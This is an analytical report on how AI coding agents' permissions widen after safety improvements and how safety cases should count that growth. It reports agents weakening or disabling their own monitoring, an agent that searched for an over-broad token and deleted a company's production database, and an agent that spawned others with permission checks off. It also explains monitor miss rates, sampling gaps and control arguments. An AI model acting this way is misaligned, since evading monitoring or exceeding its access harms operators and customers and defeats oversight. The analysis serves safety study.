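In October, OpenAI reported that agents doing routine coding work had weakened its internal safety monitoring. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the company did not rate the cases among its most severe. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI is making the monitoring harder to disable and developing tests of whether models tend to evade it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that it has also revised a review check for its coding agents. These measures further restrict the agents' access to the monitor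 but otherwise leave their access unchanged. OpenAI also said it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behavior, which makes it hard to know whether the measures will prevent further cases.

### A deleted database

Companies that use agents may respond differently from the companies that build them. On 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Jer Crane, the founder, published an account that weekend titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a password. It decided to delete a storage volume and searched for a token that would let it.

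Crane had created the token the agent found so that PocketOS could add and remove web domains. He did not know that it could also delete production data at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to destroy the backups as well. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but the next morning customers arrived at rental businesses that could not find their bookings. PocketOS used a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, around 27 April.

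Railway's main change was to make deletion less dangerous. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that deletions through the company's programming interface had taken effect immediately, while those on its website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to both. Agents can still request deletions, but the delay reduces exposure by lowering the stakes.

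Railway made less progress on permissions. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens already existed but the sign-up process did not make the choice clear, and promises to revisit that process. Months later, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* (dimau), a customer asked for a token that would let an agent read production data without changing it, and was told that Railway did not offer one.

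Railway gave agents more to do after the deletion. Its list of updates shows easier agent setup on 8 May, two weeks later, and a version of its own agent for Slack and Discord in July. Railway's *Changelog #0302* later announced cloud agents in beta. Railway was already promoting agent access the day before the deletion, so the new undo feature may have had nothing to do with this growth. Crane also kept using AI. In an ABC News interview carried by 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, he said people would be "stupid not to" use it, though he also said he had wrongly thought he was protected.

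Amazon went further and increased human control. After a series of outages that an internal briefing linked partly to AI-assisted changes, it began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for such changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon's cloud division had separately made peer review mandatory for production access after an outage involving its coding agent, Kiro. It told The Stack that an engineer's overly broad permissions caused the outage, not the AI's autonomy.

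### Widening and narrowing compared

The table compares these responses with the largest widening of 2026, the change of default in Claude Code.

| Change | Effect on agents | Who it affected | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode becomes the default | More autonomy | Claude Code users on all plans, unless they had set another mode | Still in force |
| OpenAI pauses its long-running model | Access removed | Staff using one unreleased model | Until new safeguards were ready |
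| OpenAI pauses training after the break-in | Work stopped | Its own research | Two weeks for Astra, longer for a larger run |
| OpenAI blocks the live internet | Permission removed | Models in training and evaluation | In force in October |
| Amazon requires senior approval | Less autonomy | Junior and mid-level engineers | Announced as a standing rule |
| Railway makes deletions undoable | Same access, lower stakes | Customers using its programming interface | A standing change |

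Companies sometimes narrowed permissions very quickly once they understood the danger. OpenAI began stopping evaluations on the day of the July alert, whereas Anthropic's expansion of auto mode from preview to default took almost five months. But the delay in narrowing should be measured from when the agent misbehaves, and by that measure OpenAI was often months late. A developer can widen permissions at any time, but narrowing them in response to a failure has to wait until someone finds the failure.

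The wider permissions also reached many more people. None of these failures led a developer to put its ordinary customers back on manual approval. In OpenAI's case this is fairly reasonable, because most of its published failures happened in internal tests and research without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI found that, in the same evaluation, a model's rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure could be more than a hundred times lower under ChatGPT's normal setup. The incidents were therefore much stronger evidence against its research arrangements than against Codex.

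The cases also differ in how much access came back. OpenAI's pauses were temporary by design, while the internet block and Amazon's approval requirements had no obvious end. Auto mode had no trial period after which manual approval would return unless someone renewed the change.

### Why access is hard to take back

Permissions are harder to withdraw once work depends on them. OpenAI says its restrictions after the July break-in came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". An OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi described the long-running model as "a well loved system" whose removal slowed internal work. Railway's customers had written scripts that relied on its programming interface carrying out commands immediately, so removing the delete command might have broken software that had never caused a problem. If the online shop has built its overnight refunds around the agent's access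 to the order database, taking the password away means finding someone to do the refunds.

Permissions also last until somebody removes them. Crane's token stayed on a computer long after its original task was done, and it allowed more than he realized. People usually grant access for a particular job, and once the job is finished, nobody has much reason to remember the token.

Disagreement about the cause also makes permissions harder to remove. Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, and a company that blames another's product may wait for the other company to fix it. Amazon blamed a badly configured role, which suggests narrowing permissions, but the safeguard it named was peer review, which leaves the permissions available to anyone whose colleague approves.

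Adding monitoring instead of cutting permissions is attractive because everyone can keep working, but it is a poor substitute when harm happens quickly. OpenAI's guide for outside developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo it. Such a monitor would probably not have saved the PocketOS database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

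### When a repair justifies keeping access

It can be reasonable to leave permissions alone after a failure. If one faulty safeguard caused the failure and the company has fixed it, reducing the agent's access would give up useful work for little extra safety. Railway's undo feature, for example, would have made the same mistake easy to reverse. Airlines likewise did not stop flying twin-engine aircraft over the ocean each time an engine failed.

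How good the repair must be depends on how much risk people thought they were accepting when they granted the access. Suppose the shop's agent attempts ten dangerous actions a month, and the shop thought its monitor missed 10 per cent of them, or one a month. After an accident, it learns that the monitor misses 40 per cent, or four a month. A repair that lowers the miss rate to 20 per cent halves the risk, but two dangerous actions a month still get through, twice as many as the shop originally accepted. The shop would also have to restrict the agent's access enough to halve the number of dangerous actions it attempts, or decide openly to accept more risk than before.

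A company also has to show that the repair works on failures it has not seen. OpenAI tested the long-running model's new safeguards by replaying old failures, a sensible first check but an easier test than real use. Its report of several weeks without serious circumvention is better evidence. thezvi still objects that the safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts and do little to make it less likely to try. A more capable model might find gaps that neither the old failures nor those weeks of use revealed.

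OpenAI's evidence about the Hugging Face break-in has a similar weakness. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got in. But its investigators had improved their monitoring using what they learned from this incident, so the result may overstate how early the system would catch a different incident.

Some repairs also work only if someone notices the problem in time. Railway's 48-hour delay would have given Crane, who noticed within minutes, more than enough time, but it would not have helped with a deletion that went unnoticed for as long as the Medicare breach did.

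## What safety cases assume about future use

A company that restores or widens an agent's access assumes that the agent will be safe enough under the new conditions. A safety case supports that assumption with an argument that other people can check. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmakers and hospitals have since used it.

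A safety case begins with a top claim and the setting in which the claim holds. The online shop might claim that its agent will not damage customers' orders over the next six months, provided it works during office hours on a test copy of the shop's systems, with the monitor running. The top claim is supported by sub-claims, each backed by evidence.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | If the agent works overnight on the live database |
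|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts at most ten dangerous actions a month | Logs of its office-hours work | The number could triple |
| The monitor misses at most 10 per cent of them | Tests on commands from the test copy | Nobody has measured its miss rate on live database commands |
| Nothing the agent does can reach real orders | A check of its passwords | False |

Under the original figures, one dangerous action a month gets through, but it can only damage the test copy. The evidence is still accurate after the shop widens the agent's access, but it covers a narrower job than the one the agent now has.

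### Where use enters the argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths. The developer must show, in a six-step argument, that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period (the deployment window) is below a threshold such as 0.1 per cent.

1. Describe the system and the proposed deployment. The system includes the models, other software, the people involved and their procedures. The proposal might be to give 1,000 test users access through a chat window.
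2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify assumptions about the setting that do not depend on how the AI behaves, for example that companies allowed to retrain the model will follow the terms of service.
4. Divide the system into smaller parts, such as one agent and the model that monitors it.
5. Estimate the risk that any part causes an unacceptable outcome by itself.
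6. Estimate the risk from several parts acting together.

Future use matters in the first and third steps. How much access customers will grant an agent depends on how people behave, so it belongs with the assumption that companies will follow the terms of service. But a customer can give a trusted agent the production password without breaking those terms, so a developer could thoroughly justify the assumption that companies will follow them and still be wrong about exposure.

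Clymer and colleagues require a new assessment when a developer wants to extend the deployment window, much as other industries renew certificates. A change of setting should also require one, because the safety case covers only the setting it describes. Growth within the setting is easier to miss, because the description in the first step can remain true. For example, the same 1,000 users could each start running ten agents instead of one.

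The effect of wider permissions on a safety case depends on the kind of argument it uses. An inability argument is that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, so wider permissions don't weaken it. A control argument is that the AI cannot cause a catastrophe given the restrictions on it, so removing a restriction removes part of the argument. A trustworthiness argument relies on good behavior in tests, and the agent's new work may be unlike anything in those tests.

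Clymer and colleagues expect developers to base safety cases first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness as AI systems become more powerful. In a fourth stage, people would defer to AI advisers about whether other systems are safe. If they are right, safety cases will become more sensitive to agents' permissions just as agents become useful enough for people to want to expand those permissions.

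The number of tasks matters too, because tests can miss rare failures. Suppose the shop's agent makes a disastrous mistake in one task out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. At 1,000 tasks a month, the shop can expect one disaster in about eight years, but at 50,000 tasks a month it can expect one every two months.

### Developers who respond to failed attempts

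The simplest way to add up risk would be to give each of n parts of the system the same independent probability p of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Clymer and colleagues reject this formula partly because developers would react to a failed attempt. If a company caught an AI trying to copy its weights to an outside server, it would probably watch similar systems more closely or shut them down.

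They work through an extreme policy under which the developer withdraws all its AI systems after the first clear attempt that it catches, and keeps them offline until someone approves the safety case again. A catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before the developer catches one. If attempts are independent, the probability of this, once the AI starts trying, is

P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

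For example, if the developer catches 90 per cent of attempts, the rest succeed, and the developer stops the system after the first caught attempt, the risk is 10 per cent however many attempts the AI would have made. If the developer instead kept the system running after each caught attempt, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeded would be 88 per cent, so most of the protection in this example comes from the developer's willingness to stop.

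Clymer and colleagues note that attempts are not independent, because an AI that fails unnoticed may learn how the controls work. They suggest allowing it some practice attempts before measuring its success rate. They also expect real policies to be milder, with developers withdrawing only some systems or spending more on monitoring.

All of these responses make developers more cautious. But a developer may also respond to a month without incidents, or to a monitor that seems to catch everything, by giving the agent more to do. A safety case that predicts how people will react to bad news should also predict how they will react to good news, since both reactions affect the risk during the deployment window.

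Stopping at the first attempt is also a better policy for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. No company would withdraw a coding agent because its monitor had blocked one careless deletion, and Claude Code normally continues after a block. The number of attempts therefore matters again for everyday use, and it grows with the agent's workload.

### Safety cases for a system's whole life

Feakins and colleagues argue that the AI safety cases inspired by this work focus too much on the moment of deployment. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash in testing. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to approve a decision it has already made.

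This criticism is a little unfair to Clymer and colleagues, who recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case holds and revoke approval if it doesn't. They say a case might stop holding because users discover new ways to make the AI misbehave or because the AI learns something dangerous. Neither reason covers an agent that is given more access because it has behaved well.

A whole-life safety case would give someone a reason to re-examine the agent after launch, but they would still need to know what to look for. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with two hazards, a model that hides its real goals and a model that can help people make weapons. Both hazards come from the AI itself, but a safety case for a coding agent would also have to cover the hazard that its users will trust it with more than the evidence supports.

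They describe a process in which engineers remove or reduce each hazard, and then a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. With AI agents, it can be unclear who the risk owner is. Anthropic may accept the risk that the classifier will miss some harmful actions when it releases auto mode, but the online shop decides whether those actions can reach its order database. Each could reasonably think that the other had considered the combined risk.

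British safety regulation also expects companies to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they must keep reducing it until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the same rule applied to agents, the shop would find it harder to justify widening its agent's access until the added risk cancelled out a monitor's whole safety gain. It would have to explain why it could not reasonably keep some of the reduction in risk.

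The two papers also disagree about who should make the opposing argument. Clymer and colleagues want independent experts to write a "risk case" that explains how the system could fail, so that evaluators hear both sides. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. An opposing argument seems worth having for the expansion effect, because a developer hoping to sell an agent has little reason to predict that its customers will trust the agent too much.

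### Anthropic's account of wider access

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that a year earlier its engineers would have "rejected out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine. It divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and credits better safeguards and training with reducing the likelihood. This fits the expansion effect, although Claude also became much more capable that year, which would have made the access more useful anyway.

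In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic considered the model its best aligned so far, but also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, partly because people would give it more autonomy. Anthropic compares the model to a skilled mountaineering guide, whom clients hire for more dangerous climbs.

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing it publishes to a safety case for all its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets the rules for these reports. They cover catastrophic risks, so they aren't meant to show that an online shop's database is safe. But they must address the same problem, because Anthropic's own agents work on its code and research.

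The policy's threshold for misalignment depends partly on how people use a model. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate ability to act autonomously and deceptively. A model could therefore cross the threshold because staff gave it more access, even if its abilities stayed the same. This is a strength, because a threshold based only on test scores would miss the change.

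The policy's rules for new assessments are mostly about new models.

| Change | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model | A published analysis of that model |
| Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly more risk than any it has publicly analyzed | A published analysis within 30 days |
| A safeguard described in a risk report changes | Anthropic tracks noteworthy changes and generally reports them in the next risk report |
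| An existing model gets more work or wider access | No separate trigger, so the next risk report would be the usual place to cover it |

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. The second row could arguably cover wider access, because access is part of the misalignment threshold. But it compares one model with the models Anthropic has already analyzed, so it is unclear how it applies to an analyzed model whose own access has grown. Use counts explicitly in one case: any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies as posing significantly more risk, so the next risk report must cover it.

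Wider access that results from removing a safeguard falls under the third row. Anthropic would be changing a safeguard if it let agents skip a code review, for instance, but not if staff gave the same agents ten times as much code to write.

Anthropic's earlier pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 (2025) had a clearer expiry rule. It stated the conditions under which its analysis would also cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. If a report set similar conditions for use, such as a maximum number of agents or a list of systems they may change, readers could tell when growth in use had made it out of date.

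GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act have built on policies of this kind. The choice of triggers can therefore affect more than one company.

### What the August report took for granted

Anthropic published its latest risk report of the summer on 14 August, the same day it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and Team customers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report covered the situation up to 15 July. On Anthropic's usual schedule, the next one was due between mid-November and mid-February, by which time auto mode would also be the default for Enterprise and cloud customers.

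This delay may not matter much for catastrophic risk. Anthropic argued in the report that customers' use is less risky than its own because it is probably smaller in volume and more conservative. But both are assumptions about use, and customers who let agents run for hours without approval are becoming less conservative.

The assumptions about internal use matter more. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, its strongest model at the time. Anthropic does use the model internally, but before deploying it widely, the company reviewed its risks and tried it first in places with better controls. Regulators similarly let airlines fly farther from an airport in stages. But thezvi notes that Anthropic's review was short and that most of its evidence came from earlier versions of the model.

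Experience with Mythos Preview shows why the stages matter. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting the model work more broadly as an agent inside the company. According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledges that the most concerning behavior appeared only after this review, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on networked computers had been hard to test in advance. The evidence from narrow use therefore did not include the kind of problem that wider use revealed. Even so, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model treats "deployment and usage patterns" as a background expectation.

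One argument in the August report resembles Clymer and colleagues' reasoning about failed attempts. In thezvi's summary, a model would have to think about causing serious harm so often that Anthropic would catch it at least once. thezvi doubts this, because a dangerous plan might look much like the minor misbehavior Anthropic already sees and tolerates. The argument also depends on how much of the agents' work Anthropic monitors.

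The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the sampling rates of the monitor that reads the instructions to a model and its output. The last column below shows the chance that random sampling at each rate would include at least one of ten bad actions.

| Internal traffic | Share sampled | Chance of sampling at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially harmful actions in common coding agent software | 25% | 94% |
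| Other API traffic that shows signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% |

The real chances are somewhat better, because a second monitor reads the output of many more sessions and passes on anything suspicious, but a monitor can also read a bad action and fail to recognize it. The table mainly shows how much the sampling rate depends on where the work happens. If engineers moved a job from the usual coding software to their own script, the rate could drop from one in four to one in 500, even though the model and its permissions stayed the same.

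Growth in volume has a similar effect on human review. Anthropic's researchers manually review about 50 agent sessions or parts of sessions a week. If agents did ten times as much work and the researchers still read 50, the share they review would fall to a tenth of what it is now. Automated filters could compensate by picking the 50 most worth reading, but thezvi reports that in two cases the filters removed most of the real problems along with the false alarms.

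Some agents were also not monitored at all. According to the same blog post, old instructions led one agent to start others on a sensitive computing cluster with permission checks switched off. Anthropic found out only when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. It has since added controls that would probably have prevented this, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

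Axios reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low", but the incidents made it less sure of those arguments, which is a sensible reason to change a rating. A developer would ideally change its rating when it gives agents wider access, before that access leads to an incident.

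### Who can check

Outside experts could notice that use had grown beyond what a risk report assumed, if they knew how much the model was being used. The July policy requires Anthropic to obtain a full external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and also omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. The trust that helps oversee the company can request a review at other times, but according to thezvi, it did not request one for the August report.

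Reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report and publish their opinion of its reasoning and evidence. They can say that it contains too little information about how staff use the models, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions. But the policy describes only a review of the report. It does not guarantee that reviewers can see usage logs, which they would need to check whether agents had gained more access than the report describes.

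Outside testers can find problems that a developer has missed. In work for Anthropic, one METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking the company's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. This tested how well the monitoring worked, not how much work agents were doing under it.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* came closer to addressing the second question. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff about their use of AI models, reword the questions and offer more detailed answer choices. It also said the evidence in the original February report would probably not have persuaded it that the catastrophic risk from automating research was very low, although new evidence had appeared since. The survey was designed to measure how much AI was speeding up research. With a few more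 questions, it could also record which systems staff now let agents change without asking, and whether they would have allowed this six months earlier.

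## Counting wider use in a safety case

If a survey like that found that staff had doubled what they let agents do, Anthropic would still have to work out how much of its latest safety improvement this growth had offset. The arithmetic is simple, but its inputs are hard to measure.

### Expected harm and exposure

Over a given period, an agent's expected harm is

actions × share dangerous × miss rate × severity,

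where severity is the average damage from a dangerous action that nothing stops. Exposure is the same product without the miss rate, so expected harm is exposure times the miss rate.

Suppose the online shop's agent takes 2,000 actions a month on the test copy, 0.5 per cent of them are dangerous, and each dangerous action would cost $200 to fix. Its exposure is 10 × $200 = $2,000 a month. If a person approves the actions and misses 86 per cent of the dangerous ones, the expected harm is about $1,720 a month. With a monitor that misses 11 per cent, it is $220.

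*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single shell command can replace many clicks and usually carries more authority. An agent that switches from clicks to commands may log fewer actions while being able to do more damage. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of programs that run together on a cluster). A log might record that as one action, and the severity figure would then have to reflect its scale.

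The share of dangerous actions may also rise in longer runs. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of completing 20 steps without an error. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives this figure and treats it as optimistic, because real errors are often correlated and can cascade. An agent that misreads its task at midnight may spend six hours acting on the mistake, so the shop should not assume that a share measured in short daytime tasks will hold overnight.

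### Break-even expansion

The break-even expansion is the old miss rate divided by the new one. The agent's expected harm falls if exposure grows by less than this factor and rises if it grows by more.

In Anthropic's experiment, people missed 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands and auto mode missed 116, so the break-even expansion is

910 / 116 ≈ 7.8.

Sampling error alone would allow anything from about 6.6 to 9.3.

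This calculation assumes that a person approved every action before the change, but about a quarter of Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, where the miss rate is 100 per cent. If those sessions accounted for a quarter of the exposure, the old miss rate was 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 86.4 = 89.8 per cent, and the break-even expansion rises to about 8.2. The correction is small because the testers' approvals were only slightly better than no check.

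Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions gives a much lower figure, a ratio of about 2.6. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

One possible reason for the gap is that the experiment compared misses per dangerous command, while the production study compared harm per session. If auto mode sessions contained three times as many dangerous commands as manual sessions, a 7.8-fold improvement per command would be a 2.6-fold improvement per session. The production figure would then already account for the increase in dangerous commands per session, so the shop should compare 2.6 only with growth in the number of sessions.

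Another possible reason is that auto mode does not check edits to project files. If those edits made up a quarter of dangerous actions, auto mode's overall miss rate would be 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 11 = 33 per cent, and the break-even expansion would again be 2.6, even if exposure had not grown. How Anthropic flagged sessions and how users chose their modes could also have raised or lowered the figure. The published data cannot separate these explanations, so a cautious safety case would use 2.6.

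Comparing either figure with Vorwerck's report that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions would be a mistake, because the longer stretches need not contain any extra actions. Setting nine against 7.8, for example, would suggest that auto mode had raised expected harm by about 15 per cent. If exposure instead rose by 25 per cent, as pull requests did, expected harm would be 16 per cent of its old level with the experiment's miss rates, or at most 48 per cent with the production ratio.

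### Elasticity of exposure

Break-even expansion is how much exposure can grow before it cancels out a safety improvement. How much exposure will grow because of the improvement depends on the elasticity of exposure, which is the percentage by which exposure grows for each one per cent increase in protection. Protection is 1 divided by the miss rate. If a new monitor multiplies protection by R and the elasticity is a, exposure grows by a factor of Rᵃ and expected harm changes by a factor of Rᵃ⁻¹.

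The table uses R = 7.8. Nobody has measured the elasticity for agents, so these are illustrations.

| Elasticity | Exposure compared with before | Expected harm compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same | 13% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 36% |
| 1 | 7.8 times | 100% |
| 1.2 | 11.8 times | 151% |

In Trammell's model, a company that is deploying but still below its ceiling has an elasticity of S/(S − k), which is 1 when k is zero and more than 1 when k is positive. At the ceiling, the elasticity is zero.

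Anthropic described something like an elasticity above 1 in its example of a mountaineering guide, whose greater skill and scope can "more than cancel out" greater caution. Environmental researchers call a similar pattern the rebound effect. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging AI by its effects on the planet, describes how efficiency gains can lower costs and speed up adoption enough to offset or even reverse the environmental benefit.

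For Claude Code, the pull requests would imply an elasticity of only about 0.1 if they were the whole response. They probably are not, because they don't measure whether the agents also gained access to more sensitive systems. Such access tends to expand in jumps. The shop might change nothing while its monitor's miss rate falls from 20 to 6 per cent, then give its agent the database password at 5 per cent. An elasticity estimated before that jump would be zero and would not help predict it.

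A safety case has to count all the growth in exposure during the period it covers, whatever the cause. An extra dangerous action does the same damage whether the shop allowed it because of the monitor or because of a busy Christmas. The cause matters when the shop judges whether the monitor was worth buying or predicts the effect of the next monitor.

### When the average misleads

Higher severity can cancel a safety gain faster than higher volume can. Suppose the shop lets its agent work overnight, which triples its dangerous actions, and one in ten of them now affects the live order database, where a mistake costs $10,000 instead of $200. Average severity rises from $200 to $1,180, and exposure grows almost 18-fold. The shop's break-even expansion is 7.8, so its expected harm more than doubles.

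That calculation is still too kind, because it uses the same miss rate for every action. Both independent tests of automated approval found that it missed far more when the danger depended on a rule that nobody had written down. Say the agent attempts 100 dangerous actions. Ninety are plainly dangerous commands on the test copy, and the monitor misses 5 per cent of them. Ten are ambiguous commands on the live database, and it misses 65 per cent of those. The average miss rate is 11 per cent, the same as in Anthropic's experiment. Multiplying the averages gives an expected harm of about $13,000, but adding up the two kinds separately gives

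(90 × 0.05 × $200) + (10 × 0.65 × $10,000) = $65,900,

which is five times as much. The shop should therefore calculate the harm for each kind of action and then add the results.

Better models can make this problem worse. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview took reckless or destructive actions unusually rarely, but that these actions tended to have more dramatic consequences than less capable models' mistakes. An incident count would look like progress even if the total damage had grown.

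An average miss rate also doesn't show whether misses happen together. Suppose 100 companies' agents work under the same reviewer model, and a software update leads each agent to try the same dangerous command on the same day. If the reviewer misses 11 per cent of these commands independently, about 11 will get through, and almost never more than 30. If it instead has an 11 per cent chance of misreading that command everywhere, the average is still 11, but on one such day in nine all 100 companies lose data at once. A hosting company that can restore 30 databases a day could easily handle 11 losses, but 100 would overwhelm it. Correlated misses therefore also raise the expected harm, because each customer waits longer for a repair.

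Finally, when misses become less severe, people may accept more of them. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) warns that if software can easily undo an agent's mistakes, developers may let the agent act on weaker evidence of what the user wanted, to avoid bothering the user with questions. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured in agents. If it is right, the shop cannot assume that its miss rate will stay the same after it adds an undo button.

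### Four ways to count wider use

A developer can build these calculations into a safety case in several ways. The table shows what each might look like for the shop.

| Method | What the shop commits to |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The claim covers up to 6,000 actions a month on the test copy, and the shop reassesses it before going further |
| Forecast with a margin | The shop expects exposure to double, and shows that the agent would be safe enough if it quadrupled |
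| Tightening thresholds | The agent gets the live database only if the monitor misses fewer than one in 300 dangerous database commands |
| Staged permissions | The agent gets overnight work for three months, and loses it if it reaches a live system |

A fixed limit on use requires someone to measure use and someone who must act when it exceeds the limit, but it doesn't require predicting how people will behave. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report came close to this method by listing the assumptions it relied on and what would invalidate each one. One assumption was that no major government relied on a Claude model in a way that gave it heavy influence over high-stakes decisions. Another was that progress would be gradual, which would no longer hold if a new model had at least five times as much of a certain kind of training. The report set no similar threshold for use, such as a fivefold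 increase in the number of agents.

The shop could choose its limit by deciding how much of the safety gain to keep. If the break-even expansion is 7.8-fold, it could let exposure grow 3.9-fold and still halve its expected harm. But if the break-even expansion is actually 2.6-fold, growing 3.9-fold would raise expected harm by half, and the limit should have been 1.3-fold. A limit also fails if growth takes a form that nobody counts, such as more powerful commands, or if the reassessment is a formality that only briefly delays the expansion.

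A forecast with a margin suits an organization that already knows it will expand use and does not want to reopen its safety case every month. Making the forecast requires records of what people did after earlier improvements, preferably with a comparison group. Anthropic made this kind of forecast in the pilot report. It expected customers and staff to use Claude Opus 4 more widely and with more access than its predecessor, mostly for larger versions of work they had already tried. But it gave no figure, so it would be hard to tell if the forecast was wrong.

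A forecast can predict the volume of use accurately and still miss what new work will reveal, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. The people making the forecast may also want the agent approved, which gives them a reason to keep the forecast low.

Regulators used tightening thresholds for twin-engine aircraft. Clymer and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, with lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes. They cite an aviation risk matrix that ranks hazards by likelihood and severity. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) calls for stricter controls at each higher level of Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale. Bhatia and Neuman would base the threshold mainly on whether an action can be undone, because that determines whether a failure has any remedy.

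If the shop will accept $1,000 of expected harm a month, the harm formula gives a maximum acceptable miss rate of $1,000 divided by the agent's monthly exposure.

| Permission | Dangerous actions a month | Harm from each | Highest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours, test copy | 10 | $200 | 50% |
| Overnight, test copy | 30 | $200 | 17% |
| Overnight, systems shared with other teams | 30 | $1,000 | 3.3% |
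| Overnight, live order database | 30 | $10,000 | 0.33% |

A monitor that misses 11 per cent would qualify only for overnight work on the test copy. To be 95 per cent confident of meeting the last threshold, the shop would have to test the monitor on about 900 dangerous database commands without a single miss. Anthropic's published test on real overeager actions had 52 examples. Few companies could collect 900 realistic ones, so they will often either refuse wider use or rely on a test made of near-copies, which is much weaker evidence than it seems.

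The monitor also changes after the test. When Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, retested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed. Anthropic reports that the strengthened version also missed about 2 per cent of the attacks the earlier one had caught. The change is an improvement on average, but it would be a setback for a team whose permissions depended on catching the newly missed attacks.

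Staged permissions start narrow and have rules for expanding and reducing them. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes people intervening less as an agent proves consistent and predictable. *Soei* (2026), a proposed system for recording what coding agents do, allows agents at its top level to merge and deploy code within a policy. It automatically demotes an agent if repeated tests or evidence from production push a measure past its threshold, for example after a model upgrade.

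Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, goes further and makes an agent's authority depend on whether the evidence supporting that authority still applies. In his example, a firm has tested a trading agent in calm markets. When a severe disruption hits, the agent and the policy are unchanged, but those tests no longer support letting the agent trade alone. The system therefore cuts the agent's position limits, requires human approval or lets it only make recommendations. The agent can regain authority with new evidence, but never above a ceiling that the firm has set. Shajari has tested the design only with a simulated broker.

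Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR, issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The outside body would then run private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew it whenever the agent's specifications or environment changed, such as when the agent gained a tool that can manipulate a database. This rule would cover the shop's most dangerous expansion, but apparently not fifty copies of the certified agent doing the same kind of work, so a certificate would also need a limit on volume.

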